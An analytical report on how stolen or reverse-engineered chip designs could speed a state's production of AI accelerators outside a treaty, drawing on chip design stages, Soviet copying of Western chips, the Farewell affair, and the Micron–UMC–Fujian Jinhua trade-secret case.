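# Stolen and reverse-engineered chip designs as a shortcut to AI chip production outside a treaty

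## What a chip design contains and what a copier would need

A chip design is the set of files a factory uses to make a particular chip. For an AI accelerator (a chip built to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU), these files specify the positions of billions of transistors and the wiring between them. A new accelerator normally takes years to design.

That delay matters for any international agreement that limits AI chips. A state might join such an agreement and later leave it, or break it in secret. Breakout is the period from that decision until the state has made a militarily or strategically useful number of chips, and its length determines how much time other states have to notice and respond. The state needs a chip design as well as a working factory, because a factory prints whatever pattern it receives. A state that already makes a good accelerator at home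 can keep printing it. A state whose designers relied on foreign factories, or that has no competitive accelerator, needs a new design. It can start from nothing, steal another country's files, or take apart chips it has bought. How much time copying saves depends on which files the state obtains.

### From architecture to working silicon

Companies publish little about how they design accelerators, so a research chip is easier to follow. In *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025), Scheffler, Benz and colleagues describe Occamy, an accelerator from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, from its architecture to the finished module. Occamy is small, with less than a fortieth of the peak double-precision speed of Nvidia's B200. But it has the main parts of a commercial accelerator: hundreds of arithmetic cores, two dies in one package, and high-bandwidth memory, which consists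 of stacked DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. (DRAM is the main working memory of computers.)

Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets out what the chip must do and how its parts divide the work. Occamy's designers put 24 clusters on each die. Each cluster has nine cores, eight for arithmetic and one for moving data, around a small shared memory. The files at this stage are specifications and software models. A copier with only these files would know what to aim for but would still have everything to build. Nobody would need to steal Occamy's files, because the published paper describes most of the architecture.

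Engineers then write the register-transfer level code, or RTL, a human-readable description of what the chip does in each clock cycle. RTL for ordinary logic contains very little that is specific to one factory, so a copier could read it, change it and adapt it to a different process. This makes it the most portable of the detailed design files. Occamy's RTL is public, so anyone who downloads it has roughly what a thief of RTL would have. The download doesn't include what other companies supplied. The team bought the basic logic cells from Arm, the memory controller and its physical interface from Rambus, and the memory itself from Micron. GlobalFoundries supplied the 12-nanometre process and the interposer, a slab of silicon that wires the dies and memory together. The two Rambus parts are IP blocks, reusable parts of a design that a company licenses separately, and the memory interface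 takes up a quarter of each die.

Design verification means testing before manufacture that a design behaves as specified, and is unrelated to verifying a treaty. It takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants. The files include test programs, simulated surroundings for the chip and records of what the tests covered. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at five European universities in which students simulate their designs and also load them onto reprogrammable chips, because a block that passes its own simulation can still fail when it runs with real software and peripherals.

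Someone with only the tests knows exactly how a chip should behave but has no design for it. The tests are much more useful to a copier who also has the RTL. A copier will nearly always have to change something, if only to fit a different memory interface, and without the tests there is no quick way to find out what the change broke. A copier who changed nothing might manage without them, because RTL from a finished product already has most of its errors removed.

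Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. *AutoEDA* (2025), a paper on automating chip-design software, describes a program that converts the code into an abstract network of simple logic operations, reduces the network's depth and delay, and then builds it from standard cells. These are small predesigned gates supplied by a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. A copier with only the netlist has the complete circuit and could start layout after replacing each cell with an equivalent from another factory's library.

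A netlist is hard to interpret. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), by Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, explains that an analyst working from a bare netlist typically lacks meaningful names, the boundaries between modules, and the hierarchy that shows which module belongs to which. A netlist taken from the designer's server may keep some of this information. Without it, a copier would find it far easier to reproduce the circuit than to improve it or fix faults in the first chips.

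From the netlist, engineers produce the layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually stored as a GDSII file. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides this work into five steps. Engineers and their software:

- split the die into regions for the large blocks;
- plan the grid of wires that carries power;
- give every cell a legal position;
- build a branching network that delivers the clock signal across the chip at nearly the same moment;
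- route the remaining wires through the metal layers.

The steps depend heavily on one another, so a poor division of the die at the start can cause congested wiring later. Pezzarossa and colleagues list the usual final checks, which confirm that the drawing obeys the foundry's geometric rules and matches the netlist, that signals arrive on time, and that the circuit is still equivalent to its earlier description.

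Tape-out is when the team sends the finished layout to the factory for mask making. Someone with only the layout is very close to being able to make the chip, provided they also have the manufacturing process it was drawn for. Without that process, they can work backwards. Fyrbiak and colleagues point out that an analyst can extract a netlist directly from a layout, though names and structure are lost.

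Even a finished layout needs more work before a factory can print from it. *Fundamentals of Layout Design for Electronic Circuits* (Lienig and Scheible, 2020) covers finishing the chip, arranging the drawing on the plate and preparing the mask data. This work produces the mask set, the patterned plates through which the factory prints the chip's layers. For advanced processes, engineers also distort the shapes on the plates to suit one type of lithography machine and one set of chemicals. A stolen mask set would therefore be of little use except in a factory nearly identical to the original.

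When the first chips come back, they usually have faults. Engineers check power, clock and reset, connect through a debugging port and start running software. According to the company's own summary of its survey, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents who worked on manufactured chips reported success with first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024, and the great majority went through several rounds before production. Logic errors are still a major cause, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocking and timing.

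These figures mean that the corrected files of a shipping product are much more useful to a thief than a copy taken halfway through the project. A copier who refits a proven design to another process also takes on some of the risk again, because the refit disturbs power, clocking and timing.

### Why a layout fits one factory's process

Every layout follows a process design kit, which contains the factory's rules, device models and basic cells for one manufacturing process. *Process Design Kits*, a manual page for the open-source design tool LibreLane, defines the kit as files from a foundry for implementing chips in "a specific foundry process". The design rules set the permitted shapes and distances, and the device models predict how each transistor will behave. *Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (Shaji, 2026) also lists the electrical properties of the wiring and measured data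 for the standard cells and on-chip memory.

Geometric rules can differ even between processes of the same nominal generation. SkyWater, an American foundry, and IHP, a German research institute, both publish rules for a 130-nanometre process. Two wires 0.15 micrometres apart on the first metal layer would meet the 0.14-micrometre minimum spacing in SkyWater's *Periphery Rules* but violate the 0.18-micrometre minimum in IHP's *Main DRC rules*.

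An obvious fix is to enlarge the whole drawing by 29%, which turns 0.14 into 0.18. The table shows how this changes a few other dimensions, in micrometres. The SkyWater gate length is from SkyWater's *Summary of Key Periphery Rules*.

| Dimension | SkyWater rule | After enlarging by 29% | IHP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of wires, metal 1 | at least 0.14 | 0.18 | at least 0.18 |
| Spacing of wires, metal 3 | at least 0.30 | 0.39 | at least 0.21 |
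| Opening that joins metal 2 to metal 3 | exactly 0.20 | 0.26 | exactly 0.19 |
| Length of a transistor's gate | at least 0.15 | 0.19 | at least 0.13 |

The first metal layer now passes IHP's rules. On the third, the wires are nearly twice as far apart as they need to be. The openings between layers break IHP's rule, which requires one exact size. The transistors' gates are 50% longer than IHP's shortest, which makes the transistors slower, and the chip covers about 65% more silicon. SkyWater's process also has a thin wiring layer beneath the first metal that has no counterpart in IHP's rules. No single scale factor solves all these problems. The copier has to go back to the netlist, rebuild it from IHP's cells, and place and route it again. Software does much of that work, but the copier still has to check the new layout's timing and look for new mistakes.

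A chip could still fail if its drawing satisfied every spacing rule of a new process, because the new process's transistors switch at different speeds and its wires delay signals by different amounts.

Some IP blocks make it even harder to move a design to a new process. Hard blocks are finished layouts for a single process, unlike soft blocks, which come as RTL that the buyer can synthesise for any process. Fast interfaces to memory and to neighbouring dies are usually hard blocks because they mix analogue and digital circuits. Scheffler and colleagues think these interfaces may be the biggest hurdle to a fully open accelerator, since they need expert designers and depend strongly on both the design software and the process design kit. A copier who moves an accelerator to a new process must buy, steal or design new interfaces for it. The copier could not rely on an open kit, because the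 finest one that Scheffler and colleagues list is for a 55-nanometre process, which they consider too coarse for dies like Occamy's. A state in breakout would therefore depend on its own factory having a good kit.

Tesla recently had to adapt its own chip design to two factories. Both Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC are to make AI5, its chip for self-driving systems. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*, Elon Musk said the two versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", though Tesla wants its software to run identically on both. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung had to fit the design to its own process before its version reached tape-out. The comparison between factories is imperfect because Samsung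 is using a 2-nanometre process and TSMC a 3-nanometre one, according to Jin (2026) in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*. Even so, Tesla ended up with two physical designs despite having every file and the help of both foundries, and a thief trying to make the TSMC layout at a different factory would have fewer files and no help.

### Design, manufacturing and equipment secrets

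Press reports of "chip theft" can refer to the theft of design, manufacturing or equipment secrets. Design secrets are the files described above, from the architecture to the mask data. Manufacturing secrets cover how a factory makes chips from any design it receives. The central one is the process recipe, which lists the steps in order and the machine settings. Equipment secrets include the drawings, parts and control software of machines such as lithography tools.

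If a state has a factory but no accelerator design, a stolen recipe does not give it anything to print. The recipe may still shorten breakout by raising the share of chips that work or by letting the factory print finer features. It matters most for DRAM, whose value lies largely in how companies manufacture it, and an accelerator is of little use without DRAM beside it. Stolen equipment secrets would help less directly, because the state would have to build a machine from them and learn to run it, and would still need a design.

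If a state copied a foreign foundry's recipe closely enough, it could manufacture at home from layouts drawn for that foundry, and a thief who had taken both would skip most of the refitting. It is hard to say how close the copy must be. The 130-nanometre rules above are incompatible even though they differ by only hundredths of a micrometre, and advanced processes leave less room than that.

A foundry writes a process design kit from knowledge of its own process, and chip designers use it. A foreign kit mainly helps a copier interpret a stolen layout. An engineer can use it to identify each cell and see how fast the original designers expected that cell to be, but it does not help the copier manufacture the chip domestically.

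### What the files leave out

Occamy's RTL shows that its clusters communicate through crossbars, switches that connect every sender to every receiver. It does not show that the crossbar in front of the memory needed careful tuning to be both buildable and fast, or that the designers gave up crossbars in their next chip because they scale badly. Scheffler and colleagues published these lessons, but a company would keep them in its engineers' heads and internal notes. A copier who manufactures an identical chip may never need those lessons, but one who has to adapt the design to a coarser process will run into the same difficulties without warning.

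Software is the larger omission. Occamy's cores have special units that stream data into the arithmetic hardware, and programs that use them multiply dense matrices 2.7 times as fast as programs that do not. Without the right compiler and program libraries, a state with a perfect copy of the chip could get little more than a third of its speed on this operation, the most important in AI. The state would also need firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. Occamy, for instance, calibrates the link between its two dies at startup to find faulty connections. The layout includes circuits for testing the chip, but the factory's test machines also need test programs, which are separate files, to use those circuits and identify defective chips.

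Packaging and memory come from outside the design. Each Occamy die needs a stack of Micron memory, and the dies and stacks need an interposer beneath them. If the memory makers' home countries stayed in the agreement, a state in breakout would have to rely on a stockpile of memory or make its own. Overlooking smaller details also causes delays. The shared chip in the university programme uses low-voltage signals that ordinary 3.3-volt peripherals cannot read directly, so the test board has to convert them. Pezzarossa and colleagues advise teams to settle such matters before tape-out, but a copier who received only the layout would discover them after tape-out.

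### Trade-secret law and the thefts that reach court

All of these files can be trade secrets, meaning commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. US law has two separate crimes for stealing them. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove six things, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832* (1999) sets out:

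- the defendant took, destroyed or passed on information without the owner's permission;
- the defendant knew that it was proprietary;
- it really was a trade secret;
- the defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit from it;
- the defendant knew or intended that the owner would suffer injury;
- the secret related to a product in interstate or foreign commerce.

Economic espionage shares the first three elements. In place of the rest, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or intended that the offence would benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality or agent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of the Offense Under 18 U.S.C. § 1831*. The benefit may be non-economic, as the department notes in *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, so a military gain could count. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016)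 notes that economic espionage, unlike trade secret theft, does not require the thief to know that the owner will be harmed.

A conviction for trade-secret theft therefore does not prove that any state received the files, and a conviction for either crime does not prove that anyone made a chip from them. A charge is weaker evidence, since it records what prosecutors believe they can prove. Owners can also sue, and the Congressional Research Service notes that victims may be entitled to double damages, but a settlement may leave open whether any theft took place.

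Court records also cover only the thefts that owners noticed and were willing to report. Owners can probably detect a departing employee's downloads more easily than a patient intruder on a server. Prosecutors then choose which cases to bring. *Economic Espionage*, the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance, discusses the factors they should weigh and refers to a prior-approval requirement for economic espionage prosecutions. The records therefore very likely over-represent careless employees and under-represent intelligence services. They can show what sorts of files people have managed to take, and sometimes what became of them, but we can't use them to estimate how often a state has obtained a complete accelerator design.

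## Soviet copying of Western chips

From the early 1960s until its breakup in 1991, the Soviet Union ran its own chip factories and used them largely to copy American designs. It seldom had a complete set of design files. Most of what its weapons industries asked collectors to find in the late 1970s was hardware, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public report based on information that Western governments had obtained about the Soviet programme. Soviet engineers therefore mostly worked by taking apart finished products, sometimes with the help of stolen documents.

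### The first copy

*Chip War* (2022), by Tufts University historian Chris Miller, traces the Soviet policy of copying Western chips to a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits sold in the United States. Boris Malin brought it home in his luggage after a year of study in Pennsylvania. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, examined it under a microscope and ordered Malin and other engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months.

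Soviet engineers took seven years to copy a set of Western chips, according to CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), an article on a processor history website. They opened the packages, traced the transistors and resistors, and made working drawings, which was relatively easy because each chip was only a simple logic circuit. Manufacturing them was harder, because a team of 250 people had to learn more than 300 operations from scratch. Pilot production took from 1962 to 1965. Full production began only in 1969, at a plant near Moscow, and by 1970 other Soviet factories were already making a more useful family of chips.

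Nearly all of the delay in Soviet copying came from manufacturing. A state breaking out of the treaty would avoid most of that delay if it already had a working factory, but would gain almost nothing from having the design early if it still had to build one.

The Soviet government then built a large organisation to find things to copy. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology oversaw lawful purchases and sent the intelligence services requests for whatever it could not get openly. By around 1980 the system brought in roughly 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90% of the documents were unclassified.

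### The Intel 8080, from release to copy

In April 1974, Intel released the 8080, a microprocessor (a complete processor on one chip) that handled data eight bits at a time and had about 4,800 transistors. Soviet advisers saw that such chips would matter and that their country was late. They concluded that copying existing processors would be wise, according to CPU Shack's *The Soviet CMOS 8085 CPU* (2022).

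The Kiev Institute of Microdevices began copying the Intel 8080 in August 1976 and finished its first prototypes in 1977 or 1978, according to CPU Shack (2021). The institute probably had no trouble getting samples, since the 8080 was an ordinary commercial part and the Office of the Secretary of Defense noted that Soviet collectors had easily acquired many types of Western chips for reverse engineering. The secrets at stake concerned the chip's design, and the institute could work out most of them by examining the chip. The first computer known to have used the copy, the SM1800, appeared in 1979.

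The Soviet version came about five years after Intel's original. The institute started work 28 months after Intel released the chip and had a prototype at most 28 months later. Stolen design files might have shortened the second period only slightly, because a small team could trace the chip's 4,800 transistors by hand. Files stolen before the release would have saved more time by letting the institute start earlier.

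The Soviet copy of Intel's 8080 worked well. *KR580IK80A* (2012), by Zeptobars, a group that photographs and analyses chips, found that it was a redesign that ran the same code but had different wiring and different positions for the external connections. A volunteer later recovered the full circuit and counted 4,758 transistors. Zeptobars' *Reverse-engineering of KR580VM80A / i8080 is complete!* (2015) reports that the analysis found no instruction that differed from Intel's. An RTL model made from the recovered circuit replaced the real chip in a working Soviet computer. The first Soviet version came in a 48-pin package and did not fit a socket made for Intel's 40-pin chip, but a later version did.

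Soviet chip production was much weaker than chip design. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. It suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would mean between 60,000 and 600,000 chips a year across all types. Soviet designers also often split one processor across several simpler chips, even when using technologies for which Western companies found this inefficient. The report attributed this to weak manufacturing, because single-chip processors place stricter demands on production equipment.

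The 8080 was also one of the quicker copies. The CIA estimated the delay at six years for Intel's 16-bit 8086 and seven for Motorola's 10800.

### What copying bought

Copying appealed mainly because a computer that could run another machine's programs needed little new software. The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers were modeled on the PDP-11, a popular line from the American Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and ran DEC's software without changes. In 1981 the Soviet state gave ten managers and engineers a prize for developing the machines.

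The Soviet Union and its allies did the same on a larger scale with IBM's mainframes. The first family of their Ryad computers followed IBM's System/360, and the second followed System/370. The CIA called this a low-risk decision that avoided much of the research cost and most of the software cost. By the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc seemed to be using most of the IBM system software released before 1978.

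Soviet copies of Western computers could not always run the original software. The SM-1 and SM-2 imitated a Hewlett-Packard computer but could not run its programs. By contrast, Soviet engineers designed the 1801 series of processors with their own internal structure and made later models run PDP-11 programs. A chip can be compatible with another if its instructions behave the same way, even if its transistors are arranged differently. This suggests that a state making AI accelerators could get much of the benefit of foreign software by designing its own chip to match a foreign instruction set, provided it knew that instruction set in full.

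Copying also saved skilled labour. American intelligence analysts concluded that using Western technology cut the cost of military programmes and freed domestic resources for other work, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. For example, Soviet collectors obtained an American machine for testing memory chips, made by Fairchild's Xincom business, and engineers copied its design concepts. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that this saved several hundred person-years of work. The original machine could also help engineers copy chips.

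The same report also estimates calendar time saved, which matters more for breakout. Western technology shortened Soviet military research projects by up to two years if they were well advanced and by as much as five if they were at an early stage. The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years. These figures come from Soviet managers, who had reason to exaggerate their results, and they cover weapons of every kind. The total time needed to field a new weapon stayed about the same, because designers used the time saved to make weapons more sophisticated. A state in breakout could instead finish sooner by accepting a chip no better than the one it copied.

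### How far behind the Soviets were

Estimates of the Soviet lag fell sharply between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Two of the estimates in the table come from *The Farewell Dossier*, an insider's account by Weiss, a former member of the US National Security Council staff. He gave his own figure for the early 1970s and reported one from Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. The estimate for the second half of the 1980s is from the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*.

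| Period | Estimated lag | Field | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | more than 10 years | computers and microelectronics | Weiss |
| Mid-1970s | 10–12 years | microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Late 1984 | 4–6 years | microprocessors | CIA |
| Late 1984 | 3–5 years | memory chips | CIA |
| Late 1984 | 4–6 years | minicomputers | CIA |
| Late 1984 | 7–8 years | mainframes | CIA |
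| 1985 | 4–6 years | microelectronics | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Second half of the 1980s | 5–10 years or more | information technology | Western experts, reported by the CIA |
| Written in 1994 | 15 years | computers and microelectronics | Sagdeev, reported by Weiss |

The estimates differ in what they measure. The CIA's figures for 1984 compare when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products. CIA analysts thought the American lead would be at least several years longer if they could account for volume and quality, and they expected the lead to grow slightly during the rest of the decade.

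The two sets of figures from the mid-1980s agree closely, but they are probably not independent. The Defense Department released the 1985 report without naming its author. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy, noting that the recipient might find the "graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). This suggests that the CIA wrote the report.

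The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed the improvement in Soviet chips after the mid-1970s to manufacturing equipment rather than to the copying of chips. Over about a decade the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, some of it lawfully and much of it through front companies and false export papers. They also bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before 1980, when its sale was still unrestricted. With better factories, the Soviets could then copy newer chips.

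Some American experts doubted that the lag was as large as the CIA thought. Flamm (2024), an economist, pointed out in a review of *Chip War* that the CIA compared chips on commercial sale, not the prototypes or small batches that a military programme might use. The National Security Agency had more respect for Soviet engineers. In the mid-1980s its staff found that typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow contained hidden devices that recorded what people typed. The devices dated from the mid-1970s and reportedly used state-of-the-art circuits for their time. A state may therefore be able to make a few excellent chips while it struggles to make many, which would help an intelligence service more than it would help a state that needed tens of thousands of AI accelerators.

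### Why the lag lasted

A copier who waits for a chip to go on sale stays behind the original company by at least the time that copying takes, and the company works on its next chip in the meantime. The lag shrinks only if the copier starts earlier or works faster than before.

The Soviets also could not put a copied design straight into production. According to the CIA, they adapted American microprocessors to their own manufacturing processes, much as someone with a stolen layout would have to do today. Design institutes and factories coordinated badly, and engineers sometimes had to redesign a product because the factory could not make it.

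Low production then slowed improvement. Major American manufacturers reported learning a good deal from their very large output, because it quickly showed which manufacturing steps ruined the most chips. Soviet factories had far fewer chips to learn from. In a Lux Capital interview, *There's always been a global race to develop chip technology*, Miller adds that the Soviet Union had no large consumer market for chips and could not get equipment from suppliers in Japan or Western Europe, as Texas Instruments could.

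Poor materials could also spoil a project for which the Soviets had extensive documentation. In the 1970s they lawfully bought a complete factory, along with its manufacturing documents, from a Japanese company. The factory was designed to make plated-wire memory, an early type of computer memory that stored data in magnetically coated wires. The company handed over the Yerevan plant in December 1976, with a rated capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the plant made fewer than eight million, under 5% of its rated capacity for that period. According to the CIA's account, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. By then the technology was becoming obsolete, and the Japanese company had stopped making it in 1976.

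Larger chips took longer to copy. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted that Soviet engineers would soon have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections in each chip, understand how they fitted together, and master harder manufacturing steps. It therefore expected the gap with the West to widen. Engineers today have much better ways to strip and photograph a chip's layers, but an AI accelerator has billions of transistors.

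The Soviets might not have done better with their own designs. Miller presents the decision to copy as a bad judgement by one powerful official, but the CIA listed many other causes of the lag, including rigid central planning, secrecy between institutes and managers who had little reason to take risks. These would have hurt original designs too. The Elbrus-1, an ambitious Soviet computer of the 1970s, borrowed ideas from an American machine but was much more original than the Ryad copies. Its designers meant it to use up to ten processors, but nearly all the machines a CIA source knew of had only one. At the end of 1984, the Soviets still had no supercomputer to match one that an American company first delivered in 1976. This lag was longer than the one in minicomputers, which they copied.

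Flamm adds that private semiconductor companies also tried to follow the leaders closely, usually with poor results, because the first companies to make a product gained lasting cost advantages from experience. Those advantages would matter less in breakout, because a state outside an agreement doesn't have to sell its chips, so it wouldn't lose customers by being five years late. It may need only one good enough design, and the Soviets repeatedly managed to copy such designs.

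The Soviets could also smuggle in finished chips, which was easier than copying them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that trading companies may have shipped as many as 100 million circuits a year to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

### Farewell and the doctored designs

In July 1981 the French president, François Mitterrand, told Ronald Reagan that French intelligence had a source inside the KGB's Directorate T. The source was Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell by the French, an engineer who evaluated what the directorate collected. He had photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, which named more than 200 officers of Line X, the directorate's operating arm, and listed the technology it still wanted.

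Western governments acted against the collectors. According to the 1985 report, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviets in 1983 alone. Weiss wrote that the expulsions and exposures that followed the disclosures affected about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

The evidence for sabotage is weaker. Weiss wrote that in January 1982 he proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply Line X with the items on its list, altered to look genuine but fail later. Casey liked the idea. According to Weiss, altered chips then ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. He called the programme a great success and said the Soviets never detected it.

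Weiss was in a position to know about the plan, but he was also its author, and he identified no particular chip, weapon or factory that failed. Later writers have relied on him. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson 2024), an article in an intelligence-history journal, cites him even for the founding of Directorate T. It is reasonable to believe that the CIA passed on doctored goods, but much harder to say how much damage they did.

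William Safire told the best-known story in a 2004 newspaper column, which the Taipei Times (2004) carried. He wrote that the CIA's computer sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia and credited Weiss with engineering it. Weiss's own account mentions the flawed turbines but no explosion, so the story should not count as evidence of what falsified designs can do.

Weiss argued that the operation would have succeeded even if the Soviets had found out about it, because they would have begun to doubt everything that Line X had collected. A state in breakout would face the same problem if it knew that its opponents had discovered its spies. It would have to check every stolen file before spending months making chips from it.

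In a better-documented case, Masatoshi Shima placed six false circuits as traps in the layout of the Z80, a processor the American company Zilog designed in the 1970s. Some transistors looked normal under a microscope, but an invisible treatment of the silicon kept them permanently switched on. According to an interview quoted in Yakovlev's *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor*, Shima later heard from the Japanese company NEC that the traps had delayed a copier's announcement by about six months.

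A Soviet team ran into the same traps when it began to copy the Z80 in 1990. One gate appeared to have three inputs but behaved as if it had two. At first the engineers found these traps only by probing inside the chip after a circuit failed, but they then worked out a general way to detect them. A colleague recalled that the project took nine months and four attempts. That probably understates the work, because East Germany, which had copied the Z80 years earlier, also helped the team. Early Soviet versions carried the East German chip's name on the silicon, and Yakovlev concludes that the plant first used East German chips. The plant began making copies from its own masks only towards the end of 1993.

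How far a thief can trust stolen files depends on how the thief got them. Files that an intruder copied unnoticed from the server where engineers were preparing a successful product would be hard to doctor. Files from a helpful stranger, or from a source that the other side may have discovered, are much riskier. A copier who also owns the finished chip can run the same programs on it and on a simulation of the stolen design, which should expose many functional changes. This comparison would not reliably expose a weakness that makes the chip fail after months of use, the kind of fault Weiss proposed.

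## Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In 2016 United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry, agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-owned Chinese memory company. UMC staffed the project partly with engineers from Micron, the only American company that makes DRAM, and two of them brought Micron's files with them. UMC later pleaded guilty to a crime involving one of those files, while an American judge acquitted Jinhua. The secrets were mostly about manufacturing, so they are more relevant to the memory used with an AI accelerator than to the accelerator's own design. But court documents show in unusual detail how one stolen file entered UMC's engineering work. Jinhua's factory also lost its foreign suppliers shortly before full production, so the case helps show whether a newcomer is held back by a lack of designs or a lack of equipment.

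### The agreement and the engineers

UMC and Jinhua negotiated the deal in January 2016, and Taiwan's economics ministry approved it in April. UMC would do the research, Jinhua would build the factory and mass-produce the chips, and the two companies would own the technology jointly. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), Jinhua promised $300 million for development equipment and another $400 million in fees as the work progressed. Jinhua could afford this because the Chinese government and its enterprises had given it $5.65 billion. In its account of the later plea, UMC describes the goal as two generations of manufacturing process, similar to technology that had been in mass production since at least 2012.

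According to a statement by UMC (2018), the company made DRAM from 1996 to 2010, at one point with a team of more than 150. Prosecutors said that UMC had no advanced DRAM technology when the project began. The two claims are compatible, because UMC had been out of the business for about six years by then.

Stephen Chen ran Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary and the factory that made its 25-nanometre DRAM. He had led the subsidiary, then named Rexchip, before Micron bought it in 2013. He resigned in July 2015, joined UMC in September as a senior vice president, helped negotiate with Jinhua and took charge of the project. In February 2017 he became Jinhua's president. Someone with that experience could have helped Jinhua a great deal without taking any files.

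Chen hired two engineers from his old company. J.T. Ho, a process integration manager, joined UMC in November 2015. Kenny Wang told Micron in April 2016 that he was leaving to work for his family's business, and started at UMC two days later. According to *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua*, a legal case study (Erie, 2025), UMC offered Wang his old salary, plus a bonus if he signed a second contract with Jinhua and worked in mainland China. UMC has stressed that fewer than 10% of the project's staff had ever worked for Micron, but the staff at times numbered nearly 300, so that could still mean more than twenty people.

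### What the files contained

According to the indictment, Wang downloaded more than 900 Micron files in the weeks before he resigned and copied them to USB drives and his Google account. Ho had allegedly taken Micron files the previous October. Prosecutors listed seven documents as trade secrets and counted Micron's DRAM process as a whole as an eighth.

| Document | Contents | Kind of secret |
|---|---|---|
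| 25-nanometre process traveler, 233 pages | every manufacturing step, with specifications | manufacturing |
| Implant conditions table | settings for the implants that create each type of transistor | manufacturing |
| Implant conditions for tracking software | data for following chips through the factory | manufacturing |
| 25-nanometre design rules | permitted distances between elements and how to layer them | manufacturing, for use by designers |
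| 20-nanometre process traveler, 302 pages | the same for the next generation | manufacturing |
| "1x" process traveler, 360 pages | the same for Micron's most advanced DRAM | manufacturing |
| "1x" process summary, 260 pages | what Micron changed between generations, and why | manufacturing |

A traveler is a process recipe that a factory with suitable machines could follow from start to finish. The process summary might have been just as useful to experienced engineers, because it contained Micron's settings and also its reasons for them, which copiers seldom get.

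Prosecutors also alleged that UMC and Jinhua put information from two of the travelers into five patents and a patent application, all naming Ho as an inventor. They said nobody could have obtained this information by reverse engineering. That is plausible for many manufacturing secrets, since examining a finished chip reveals its structure but few of the temperatures, gases and timings used to make it. The Justice Department later dropped the patent allegations against UMC.

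UMC's IT department found Micron material on Ho's work computer. Chen then approved two laptops kept off the company's network, so employees could open Micron's files without the department noticing. UMC admitted this when it pleaded guilty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*. When Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The investigators recovered only one of the two off-network laptops, because someone had wiped and hidden the other. UMC's engineers may therefore have used more of Micron's material than anyone could prove.

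### How one file changed UMC's design rules

The file at the centre of UMC's guilty plea was the design-rules spreadsheet, Micron's secret counterpart to the rules that SkyWater and IHP publish.

According to the indictment, Wang downloaded the spreadsheet from Micron's servers on 28 February 2016, while he still worked there, and emailed it to his UMC address on 22 May. In July or August, a UMC employee told him to supply Micron's figures. According to *UMC and its high-ranking employees were found guilty* (2020), a legal blog's summary of the judgment, the Taiwanese court identified this employee as Rong Le-tien, the manager who supervised Ho and Wang. Wang then opened the spreadsheet on his UMC laptop and passed on the figures, which UMC's staff used to complete the design rules for their own 32-nanometre process. The figures went into version 0.1 of UMC's layout rules, which UMC approved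 on 1 August. In its own, shorter account, UMC agrees that an employee put parameters from the file into an early draft that August.

Companies normally find the minimum distances in their design rules by experiment. Engineers print test patterns with a range of gaps, measure which ones short-circuit or leak current, and choose the smallest gap that works reliably. They repeat this when the process changes, and each round can take weeks because the wafers have to go through the factory. Micron's spreadsheet was at revision 13, so its engineers had presumably been through many rounds. With Micron's figures, UMC could start from distances that already worked in a 25-nanometre factory and test values close to them. According to the blog's summary, the Taichung District Court found that Wang's information saved UMC considerable time and money, but the summary doesn't say how much of either.

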